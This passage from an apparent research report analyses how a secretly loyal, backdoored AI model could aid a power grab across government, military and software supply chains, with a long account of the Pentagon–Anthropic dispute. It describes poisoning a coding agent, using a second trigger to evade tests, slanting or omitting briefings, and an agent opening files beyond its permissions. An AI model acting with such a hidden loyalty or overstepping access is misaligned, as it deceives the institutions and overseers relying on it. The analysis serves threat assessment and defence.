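
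To illustrate the size of the constraint, suppose a hypothetical intelligence service has 50 people who can run a difficult intrusion, and each can manage two networks at a time. The service can work in 100 networks at once. To work in all 18,000 networks that received the Orion update, it would need 9,000 skilled, discreet and willing people. A government might conceivably assemble a staff of that size over many years, but a general or company executive plotting against his own government almost certainly could not.

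A secretly loyal AI agent could remove the need for such a staff. The copy in the finance ministry would know that ministry's procedures because it works there, and might delay one payment that an opponent of its principal was counting on. In the defence ministry another copy might leave a warning out of a briefing. A third, at the railway company, might do nothing for a month because auditors were checking its records. No officer abroad would have to study the railway company to arrive at that decision. (Whether the copies could also act together is a separate matter, and the bottleneck would loosen even if they never did.)

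The second premise therefore needs new wording:

> 2. A secretly loyal AI agent can choose actions to suit the situation in many places, without a human operator for each.

The first premise can stand, as long as nobody stretches it from ciphers to compromised hardware in general.

The new wording is more accurate than the old, but it is harder to defend because it makes a much larger claim. Any model with permission to send an email can act. The new wording requires a model that can use discretion on behalf of a hidden principal, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether current methods can produce one. If they cannot, the most an attacker could install today is a fixed act like Stuxnet's, distributed on something like CrowdStrike's scale, which would still be worth worrying about.

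Secret loyalty seems largely unnecessary for overcoming the shortage of human operators, since any capable AI labour could do that. A spy service with ordinary backdoors in thousands of networks could assign an openly loyal AI agent to each victim, without tampering with anybody's model. The advantage of a secretly loyal model is its position. An intruder's agent has to break in, keep a connection open to its controllers and work with stolen permissions, while the loyal model is already inside, doing a job the institution gave it with permissions the institution granted. The value of this position depends on what those permissions cover, and a model that may only draft text would gain much less from it than one that can approve payments.

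A model's discretion is also a risk for the principal. Stuxnet's makers knew exactly what their program would do, so they could rehearse the attack on similar equipment before releasing it. An SVR officer who was unsure whether to open a file could ask his superior. Someone who trains a model to "advance my interests" and then leaves it alone in a thousand offices can't rehearse what it will do or advise it when it is unsure. He has to hope that every copy understands his interests as he does and judges risk at least as well as a trained officer would. A single copy that forges a document clumsily could expose him. A cautious conspirator might therefore prefer a narrower tool, even if a fully loyal model were available.

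## How many institutions one AI model reaches

A secretly loyal model in a single office would be about as useful to its principal as a bribed official with the same job. It would be far more useful if the third premise is right and many sectors use the same model. Adoption figures, some of which ran into the millions by late 2026, are only a rough check on that premise because most of them count everyone who has opened a program. A clerk who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email and an officer whose agent files reports for him every day both count as users. If the same secretly loyal model served both, its principal would get almost nothing from the clerk and possibly a great deal from the officer.

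What counts as "the same model" also matters. A loyalty would sit in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so every copy of those weights would have it, whatever the product's name. A model that another company trained separately is a different model. Suppliers sometimes tune a model further for a large customer, which might remove a loyalty by accident but might not. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that in the 2024 experiment with models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, simple attempts to remove the trigger failed and the models learned to hide their reasoning instead. It seems safest to treat an army's tuned copy as the same model as the public version until someone shows otherwise.

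### Civil government

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which does much of the US government's buying, signed "OneGov" agreements for OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These agreements make it easier for agencies to buy the products but don't show that anyone uses them. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that some departments have given frontier models to all their staff, and that congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as the public. Staff use them for background research, memos, summaries of bills and first drafts of letters.

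A secretly loyal model's presence in Congress may matter more to a power grab than another hundred thousand users in the departments. Suppose a president's adviser wants to postpone an election by decree. The same model might help draft the decree and summarise it for the legislators who would have to fight it. A slanted summary could delay the opposition by a day or two. It could hardly do more, since a chatbot in a congressional office has only the information a staffer gives it, and its text has no effect until somebody uses it.

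Civil servants seem to use AI often. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of federal employees used it daily or several times a week. (Their summary overstates this by shortening it to "daily".) The figure doesn't show which models these employees used or whether any of the models had tools, and both matter more to a conspirator than how often employees use AI.

### The armed forces

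The Pentagon has published many more numbers, and they do not all agree. In 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Banerjee and Aarne give an older figure, a rise in the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. These sums are all ceilings on spending and a poor guide to how much the Pentagon uses AI.

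In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial models. Google's Gemini was the first model available. ChatGPT and Grok were added at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was not added because of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over how the military may use it.

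About 80,000 people in the Department of Defense, since renamed the Department of War, were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official. GenAI.mil passed a million unique users within two months, according to the department's announcement, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By May 2026 it had 1.3 million. In September, Mazol put the total at 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

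That same week, a senior official gave a higher figure of more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). This figure and Mazol's lower total can't both be right if they count the same people, because the users in one week can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. Mazol's number may have been out of date, since *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) had already reported 1.7 million users in early July. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) said 3 million people were using the platform, but the Pentagon's announcement of the same partnership gave 3 million as the number who would have access.

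Most of these people used the platform lightly, at least at first. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports that 1.3 million users sent "tens of millions of prompts" in its first five months. Even if the total was just short of 100 million, each person averaged fewer than 80 prompts, or under four a week. The average includes a core of heavy users, who seem to use generative AI "pretty much every day" and whom Mazol put at about half a million in September. Some early users praised the platform for memos, slides and award paperwork, while others doubted it could do much more.

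The number of agents should be more informative, since agents can act. A senior official said that the workforce had built 100,000 of them on GenAI.mil by April 2026, but about a week later the Pentagon announced "hundreds of thousands". The word "agent" probably covers very different things here. ChatGPT Mil, the version on the portal, lets people set up custom GPTs, chatbots with saved instructions and files for one recurring job, such as filling in travel forms. Many of these would not count as agents in the sense used in this report, because they don't send or change anything. Others replace real work. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent, built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Nobody has published how many of the 100,000 are of each kind.

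### Models on classified networks

Kwon and colleagues have written that frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks. Official statements support only part of this claim. Millions of people have access to GenAI.mil, and between one and two million have used it, or slightly more if the highest count is right. But the models on the portal are cleared only for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's category for sensitive unclassified data. In September, Mazol still described their expansion to the secret and top-secret networks as a future step.

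Frontier models also run on classified networks. On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, NVIDIA, Reflection and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, would supply AI for them. Several of these eight companies are better known for chips and data centres than for their own models, so the list does not mean there are eight competing models. The announcement does not say how many people use those networks. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) about how little the Pentagon had told Congress and the public about its use of these tools.

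The nearest thing to a public count is the number of people who use the Maven Smart System, software that combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and maps to help commanders find and choose targets. The US government owns it, and the American company Palantir develops it. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. A March 2026 report carried by ArcaMax says that Maven had integrated Anthropic's Claude and that American forces were using the system widely against Iran. Not every Maven user works with a language model, and some people presumably use models on classified networks outside Maven, but the documented number is much closer to a hundred thousand than to millions.

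A hundred thousand people in these positions may matter more than a million who draft memos. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, about ten times what they could have managed before they had it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The system also processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. No human staff could reread more than a small fraction of those pages to see what a model had left out.

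Maven is also spreading into new kinds of work. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region or field, use it for intelligence and operations. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that it is also used for logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The Marines now file their situation reports through it. They opened it to every command, including the reserves, in October 2026, although only about 5,500 Marines had used it in a month that summer. An intruder who once had to break into logistics and readiness systems separately might now reach both through one login.

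But Maven is a platform, and its owner can replace the model inside it. As of September 2026, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Someone who had spent years getting a secret loyalty into one supplier's model could have lost his whole position on the classified networks within months over a contract dispute, even if no one suspected him. Crypto AG's customers, by contrast, often kept the same machines for years. A model supplied through software contracts can reach many institutions much faster than such hardware, but it can also be removed from them faster.

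### Code that runs where the model does not

In the private economy, knowing who writes firms' software would reveal more about whether many sectors share a model than counting the firms that use AI. A bank and a port would both be included in that count, but if their models come from different suppliers, they have no single fault in common.

Major technology companies report that AI generates 25–30% of their new code, according to Banerjee and Aarne, who cite statements by the heads of Microsoft and Google. Those statements are now old, and the share is probably much higher today. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025, but he is not a typical programmer because he builds such a tool. These figures do not show how carefully a person read the code before it went into a product.

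A model can indirectly reach institutions that never chose it, including some that deliberately refused it, through the software it helps write. Suppose a water company bans AI from its offices but buys its billing program from a firm whose programmers use a coding agent. If the agent left a weakness in the login page, the water company's program has that weakness, and the company has no model to inspect and no AI supplier to question.

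However, code written by a secretly loyal model lacks the model's judgment. A secretly loyal agent inside the water company could decide each day whether to act, but the weakness it wrote into the billing program stays the same until someone exploits or repairs it. On the scale of actuation, such a program can disable something, carry out one fixed act or let in a human operator, but it cannot adapt.

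Banerjee and Aarne imagine a case, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers poison a coding agent to reach many codebases at once. In the scenario, AI writes about 95% of the new code at the top American technology companies. The officers have spent years planting flaws in individual codebases, each of which took dedicated effort, but now they need to corrupt only one model. They steal the passwords of engineers at an AI company and learn how its filters screen training data, so that their poisoned code will get through.

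The finished agent plants so few flaws that their number stays within the normal range for AI-written code. Millions of engineers use it. The company takes nine months to discover the tampering, and by then nobody can tell which of the programs updated during that time are safe, so government and industry have to rewrite years of work.

Programmers review and test code before they use it, which gives some protection. Code also stays on file, so a suspicious customer can re-examine it a year later, which he can't do with chatbot advice that an official has forgotten. But testing often misses the kind of flaws in this scenario. One example is a race condition, which causes a fault only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. A payment program might check that an account holds $100 and then pay it out, even though a second payment had emptied the account in between. Tests that make one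 payment at a time would never reveal this fault.

A reviewer who finds such a flaw will probably fix it without investigating further, since ordinary programmers make the same mistake. Suppose the agent plants 10,000 flaws and reviewers catch 95% of them. The remaining 500 could be plenty for a spy service, and the ones caught look like unrelated accidents. The AI developer could do better than reviewers by giving its agent the same task twice, once with signs of an American customer and once without, and comparing the number of flaws. But the attackers Banerjee and Aarne describe can get around this test by requiring a second trigger, such as a particular company's name, that is unlikely to appear in the developer's tests.

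Review may also come to depend on AI. According to Edwards, the Pentagon is piloting agents that would automate part of its "authority to operate" process, the approval software needs to run on the department's networks. If the same model wrote a program and prepared the evidence that the program was safe, the approval would add little protection against that model.

The scenario is least convincing about what happens after the flaws are in place. The Chinese services gain administrative access to payment systems, military systems and infrastructure, and launch a coordinated attack. Corrupting the coding agent would spare them much of the work of getting in, but they would still have to work out what to do inside each bank or ministry. Like the SolarWinds intruders, they would need skilled operators for each target, or capable AI agents of their own.

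### What a model sees and changes in each sector

| Sector | What the model typically sees | What it can change | Suppliers present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian offices | Policy papers, letters and whatever else staff give it | Text that an official may then use | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under the 2025 agreements |
| Congress | Bills, correspondence and background research | Text that a staffer may then use | Largely the same commercial products as the public |
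| Military administration | Sensitive unclassified documents on planning, contracts and logistics | Drafts, forms and reports, plus whatever an agent's permissions allow | Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| Military operations | Intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and, increasingly, supply and budget data | Which targets and options a commander sees, and some routine reports | Palantir for the platform, with Anthropic's model in it in early 2026 |
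| Software production | Source code and its documentation | Code, subject to review and testing | Anthropic and several competitors |
| Firms that only buy software | Nothing, if they use no AI themselves | Nothing directly, though flawed code can open their systems to an operator | None directly, but any model that their software makers use |

The same few companies recur in the last column, which partly supports the premise. OpenAI and Google supply both civilian offices and military administration. But a shared supplier is weaker evidence than a shared model, because a company may sell an old model to one customer and a new one to another, and only one of them might have a secret loyalty.

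The second column understates what a model could learn. MeriTalk quotes Garrett Lee, a manager at the technology company Broadcom, who imagines a military logistics office that gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment data and deployment plans, each properly protected. When someone asks which units will have trouble over the next 60 days, the system produces an assessment of the force's weak points that was in none of the documents. With a rigged cipher machine, the owner's analysts had to combine such information themselves.

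Most entries in the third column are text that a person may or may not use. Even text can reach several institutions, as shown by an agent built for the White House task force on the football World Cup. The Army captain whose team built it worked with staff from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military, and the agent cut the time for a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Officials get their reports sooner, but they also come to depend on one program for their first account of an event, and it could leave the same detail out of every report.

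### Many countries or many functions

Crypto AG's machines were in more than 60 countries by the lower count, but they did only one job in each. Almost all of the figures above on AI models come from one country, where the same few suppliers' models help to draft laws, contracts and letters, summarise intelligence and write software.

There is much less evidence from other countries. OpenAI lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a partnership is far more limited than giving everyone in a ministry access to a model. Singapore's foreign minister has an AI agent, but he built it for himself.

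Which kind of reach is more useful depends on what the principal wants. A spy service that wants to know what 60 governments are thinking would prefer Crypto AG's. Someone who wants to take over his own state has little use for other governments' cables, but could gain a great deal from a model used by the legislature, the army and the companies that write the banks' software. So the model's narrower spread across countries does little to weaken the argument about power grabs.

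An AI model's reach can also be compared with that of human insiders. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that governments should treat AI models in sensitive posts as potential insider threats. Their examples of human insiders include Robert Hanssen of the FBI, Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Terry Childs, who ran the city of San Francisco's fibre-optic network and withheld control of parts of it. All three did serious damage from inside a single organisation. A foreign service that wanted people in as many American institutions as Google's or OpenAI's models now serve would have to recruit at least dozens, and any one of them might confess.

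The third premise therefore survives with a more modest wording:

> 3. A few suppliers' models are in use across many sectors of at least one large state, mostly to read, summarise and draft.

AI deployment is still limited in the roles a conspirator would most want to control. None of the figures above shows a frontier model that can move troops or release public money on its own. The Pentagon may also lack the computing power to put capable agents everywhere. Stanley said in September that AI was "getting put into everything" and that this scared him, mainly because the department lacks the capacity.

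Even the units keenest on AI agents limit what the agents may do on their own. The US Army's cyber command has planned an entire network defence team of AI agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. The agents trained in an isolated test environment before they began to work on the Army's own network, where human operators check what they do. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, asked "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?", and the Army has yet to decide which responses to an attack the agents may carry out themselves.

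## What a deployed model may do and who can direct it

General Eubank asked whether people are ready to let an agent take action, and an office can allow this by degrees. It can let a model answer questions, draft documents, propose actions for someone to approve, act unless someone stops it, or act alone. Under the second premise, a secretly loyal agent needs no human operator. How useful this is to a principal depends on what each office permits the model to do and whether the principal can still reach the model after it is deployed.

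### Five levels of permission

| Permission | Government or military example | What must happen before anything changes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | StateChat, when a diplomat asks it a question | The diplomat believes the answer and acts on it |
| Draft | The first version of a letter from a congressional office | A staffer edits the letter and sends it |
| Propose for approval | Maven, when it helps a commander choose targets | The commander approves |
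| Act subject to veto | Agents on the US Army's network, if the Army lets them respond to attacks while operators watch | Nothing, unless an operator steps in |
| Act alone | A fully autonomous weapon (a disputed use, not a known deployment) | Nothing |

A deployed model's permissions depend on the office using it. One copy could answer questions at a tax office while another with the same weights controls a firewall at an army base, so the same secret loyalty could come with very different powers.

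A conspirator would gain most from the step from requiring human approval to allowing only a veto, because the agent then goes ahead when people do nothing. If the officer on duty is asleep, for example, it acts instead of waiting for his approval.

Human approval can also become a formality. Military officials say AI speeds up the "kill chain", the steps from gathering intelligence to a strike. Policy still requires a human in that chain, but the Foundation for American Innovation argues that people delegate more to AI as it becomes faster and more reliable. American forces struck a thousand targets on the first day of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had shared the approvals evenly around the clock, each would have had almost half an hour per target. With three officers, each would have had about four minutes per target, which is probably too little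 time to look beyond what the system showed them.

A defence official said that parts of US Central Command used Claude in Operation Epic Fury, after the military had spent hundreds of hours training the model under rigorous human oversight, according to Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology*. Oversight of the training does not show how closely anyone checked the model's work during the operation. Even a commander who carefully examines every proposal can miss a target that the model never proposed.

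No government is publicly known to let a frontier model fire a weapon by itself. Dozens of scientists and researchers at OpenAI and Google told a court in March 2026 that existing AI systems could not do this safely or reliably (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). AI agents that act alone in government probably have much smaller jobs, like the agent that schedules tasks for Singapore's foreign minister.

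The second premise describes something a capable agent could do but few offices yet allow. At present, a secretly loyal model in government would mostly have to work through people.

### Advice that people carry out

Suppose an interior minister's office asks a model for options before a large demonstration in the capital, and the model secretly serves the head of the security service. The model's only action is to write a memo with three lawful options: declare a state of emergency, move the march to a park, or let it go ahead. It lists the emergency first and gives it the fullest legal reasoning. An official in a hurry shortens the list but keeps the order. The minister picks the first option and sends the police chief a signed instruction.

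Editing may not remove the slant from an AI's draft. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the AI's initial choices can steer even a staffer who then revises the draft heavily. This is plausible because people usually improve a draft instead of starting again, but the Foundation does not measure the size of the effect.

Omitting information is probably safer for the model than slanting it, because an omission leaves the reader no false statement to check. The Foundation's example is a model that is "blind" to intelligence that would incriminate the person it favours. An analyst might, for instance, ask for a summary of 400 reports on a general, three of which mention his night-time meetings with regimental commanders. If the summary omitted those three, the analyst would have to read the reports himself to find out, and even then he might take the omission for an ordinary mistake.

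Refusals are much easier to notice. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic found out and worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Nothing in the court record suggests malice. A model that refused to pass on a warning on the night of a coup would be just as noticeable, but the coup might be over before anyone could fix the model.

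Influence through advice stops when the reader has another source or when the people who have to act are unwilling. If the analyst's colleague heard about the general's meetings from a driver, the summary fails to mislead and may draw attention to the model. A memo may persuade a minister who was already half inclined to declare an emergency, but it is very unlikely to persuade a colonel to fire on the crowd if he thinks that would be murder.

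Slanted advice is also an unreliable way to control any particular decision. Suppose that putting an option first makes officials five percentage points more likely to choose it. Over 1,000 decisions, this changes about 50 outcomes. A conspirator could use this over several years to get friendly officers promoted into the right posts and awkward investigations dropped. But a coup may depend on one decision, such as whether a garrison commander opens his gates, and the model would change that decision only one time in 20.

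### When an agent goes further than expected

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Whatever the agent's purpose, the incident shows that an agent may be able to do more than an office's list of permissions allows. Opening a file only involves reading it, so the case is weaker evidence about whether agents can change things they were not supposed to touch.

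The rules on how people may use a model can be just as hard to enforce. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon's suppliers prohibited certain uses of Claude, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had no technical means of enforcing those limits and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

Withholding access to a system limits a secretly loyal model more firmly than instructing the model not to use it. If a ministry's drafting assistant has no link to the treasury's payment system, it can't pay anyone, however loyal it is to its principal. A secretly loyal assistant that had the link but was told not to use it would obey only as long as that served its principal.

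### The return channel

Crypto AG's customers sent their messages over channels that the firm's owners could intercept. A model's work may never leave the building, so what reaches the principal depends on where the model runs.

According to the court record in the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Judge Rita Lin wrote in her order that neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or access, alter or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. Other suppliers may have different arrangements.

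Suppose a foreign intelligence service has given such a model a secret loyalty, and the model summarises a war plan. The model has the full plan, which is more than a codebreaker might get from a few intercepted messages, but it has no way to send it to the service. Its summary stays on an isolated network, where only cleared staff can read it. Some text eventually leaves such networks in orders or public statements, but this would give the service only fragments of the plan. If the same staff had sent the plan over a rigged cipher machine, the service could have read it soon afterwards.

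But isolating the model does not remove its loyalty, which was already in the weights. The model could still leave a warning out of the summary, and it could do more if it had permission to act. It would not need a message from its principal to start. It might read about a disputed election in the day's press summary and decide that it was time to act.

The isolated model has no way to learn that the plan has changed. Suppose its principal falls out with a general and then, six months after the training, allies with him. The model might go on sabotaging the general, since nobody outside can tell it to stop. The next chance to correct it comes with a new version. According to Lin's order, a supplier cannot patch a Claude model like conventional software and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Each replacement gives the principal a chance to send in new orders, but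 it is also a risk, because the old loyalty disappears with the old model and he has to get a new one through training.

All this assumes that the principal is outside the network. A principal who is a minister, general or senior official with an account on it can read the model's briefings and type instructions like any other user.

| Compromised product | Do secrets reach the principal? | Can he send new orders? | Can the product act? |
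|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged cipher machine | Yes, if he can intercept the messages | No | No |
| Loyal model on a connected network | Possibly, if someone can collect its output | Possibly | Yes, as far as its access allows |
| Loyal model on an isolated network, principal outside | Hardly at all | Only with a new version | Yes, as far as its access allows |
| Loyal model on an isolated network, principal among its users | Yes, in its answers | Yes | Yes, as far as its access allows |

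A loyal model on an isolated network may well be less useful than a rigged cipher to a foreign intelligence service that wants secrets. The isolation is much less of a problem for an insider who wants to seize power at home, and it might even help him by keeping outsiders from examining the model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 two American courts considered who can direct a deployed model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting it on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated AI's surveillance capabilities. The Pentagon denied any interest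 in either use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, but it would not let a supplier set the limits.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

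Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

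Some civilian offices removed Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. The Pentagon formally made the designation on 3 March under two laws, and two days later its chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products off its systems within 180 days. That period ended on 1 September. A court had suspended part of the ban by then, and in September the Pentagon was still preparing to move its classified work to other models.

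The delay may be partly because a military command comes to depend on a particular model. The official who described Central Command's use of Claude told Defense One that replacing it would not be quick or easy, because a model trained on a command's own combat data will outperform a rival company's model. The Pentagon kept using Claude for months, including during a war, after publicly calling its maker a threat. A secretly loyal model might also stay in use for some time after officials began to distrust it.

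#### Claims about control

The Pentagon's case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The government's first court filing, in March, repeated the claim that the company might disable or alter the model before or during operations if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. Another defence official, who evaluates such threats, told Defense One there was "no evidence of supply-chain risk" from the model.

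Anthropic denied having such control. In April it told the appeals court in Washington, D.C. that it had no visibility into a model the Pentagon had deployed and no "kill switch" for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. It added that the Pentagon could test each model before using it.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions, and by the summer the government's lawyers described the threat as "model poisoning". Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes them calling AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a hearing on 30 July.

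#### The rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation made under the other law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war.

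Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this to mean covert acts, which do not include openly insisting on contract terms. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. As evidence, she cited an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

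On 25 September, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority found that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a critical defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

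The Pentagon's ban on Claude in its own systems and in its contractors' work for it therefore stands, while the broader measures that Lin struck down do not. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

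### What the dispute implies for a hidden loyalty

Nobody showed that Claude had a secret loyalty, and the restrictions at issue were public. The arguments on both sides are still relevant to what a secretly loyal model could do.

If the government's original claim had been right, Anthropic could have directed a product inside the Pentagon's systems from outside, much as the SolarWinds intruders could with their targets. That would have been dangerous, but the Pentagon could have ended it by cutting the connection. The government abandoned this claim, and the appeals court still ruled in the government's favour. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

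Anthropic's reply is a good answer to the fear of a remote switch, but it does not rule out a secret loyalty, which needs no access after deployment. The same isolation could even protect a secret loyalty, because a static model keeps whatever disposition it had when it was installed. If an AI company discovered that one of its engineers had tampered with a model's training a year earlier, it couldn't repair or shut down the copies on a classified network. It could only warn the customer, supply a clean replacement and wait for the customer to test and install it.

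The later argument about "model poisoning" describes much more closely how a secret loyalty would get into a model. It was a weak argument against Anthropic in particular, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Lin observed that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. This is a good legal point for Anthropic, but if Claude is no riskier than its competitors, replacing it with one of them would leave the Pentagon with roughly the same risk of a hidden loyalty.

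Both sides also relied on the Pentagon's testing. The testers and the cloud companies that host Claude give each new model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Such tests should catch a model that has become generally worse or is biased on common questions. But they could easily miss a loyalty that shows only when a particular general stands to gain, unless a tester happens to ask about him. Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly missed the loyalty in their study, even though they were looking for it.

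The appeals court's ruling could make it easier to remove a model that officials suspect, but can't prove, is disloyal, because the government no longer has to show malice. But it also gives the government more power over a supplier that refuses its demands. An official who wanted a model to favour him could threaten to exclude the company from defence work, and the company might find it hard to show in court that this was his motive.

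The Foundation for American Innovation thinks the pressure could be implicit. The executive branch buys the companies' models, grants export licences for the chips they need and decides whether to bring antitrust cases against them, so companies have reason to anticipate what officials want. The bodies now able to evaluate frontier models for the government are also part of the executive branch. Their officials have good reason to check whether a model is secretly loyal to China or to an AI company's chief executive, but much less reason to check whether it is loyal to their own superiors. The Foundation therefore wants Congress to have its own evaluator, perhaps within its audit office, GAO, that could test the models used by all branches of government.

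## Acting in many institutions at once

An evaluator in Congress would be useful only if it still worked when the executive's evaluators had failed. The same is true of other institutions that restrain one another. If an interior minister has the police arrest an opposition leader without grounds, a judge can order her release, a newspaper can report the arrest and legislators can demand an explanation. But if on the same night the court's model puts her lawyer's petition at the bottom of the pile and the legislators' model leaves the arrest out of their morning briefing, the minister gains a day in which hardly anyone can stop him.

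The fourth premise, that copies of a model can act at the same time, requires the copies to share the fault and use it at the same moment. There is much better evidence that copies share faults than that they could coordinate their timing for a hidden principal.

### One fault in five institutions

Reliability engineers have long worried that a single cause can make several parts of a system fail at once. A power station might have two cooling pumps, each of which fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on the same day only once in 10,000 days. But if both run off one cable, a break in the cable stops both. To avoid this kind of shared failure, data centre operators keep copies of data on separate power supplies and in separate racks, according to *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026).

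Suppose a conspirator needs five institutions and has a 0.1 chance of corrupting each one, regardless of what happens at the others. His chance of corrupting all five is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. Now suppose all five rely on one AI model, which he has a 0.01 chance of compromising, and that compromising it would give him control of all five. His chance of success is now one in 100, a thousand times higher, even though he is only a tenth as likely to compromise the model as to corrupt any single institution.

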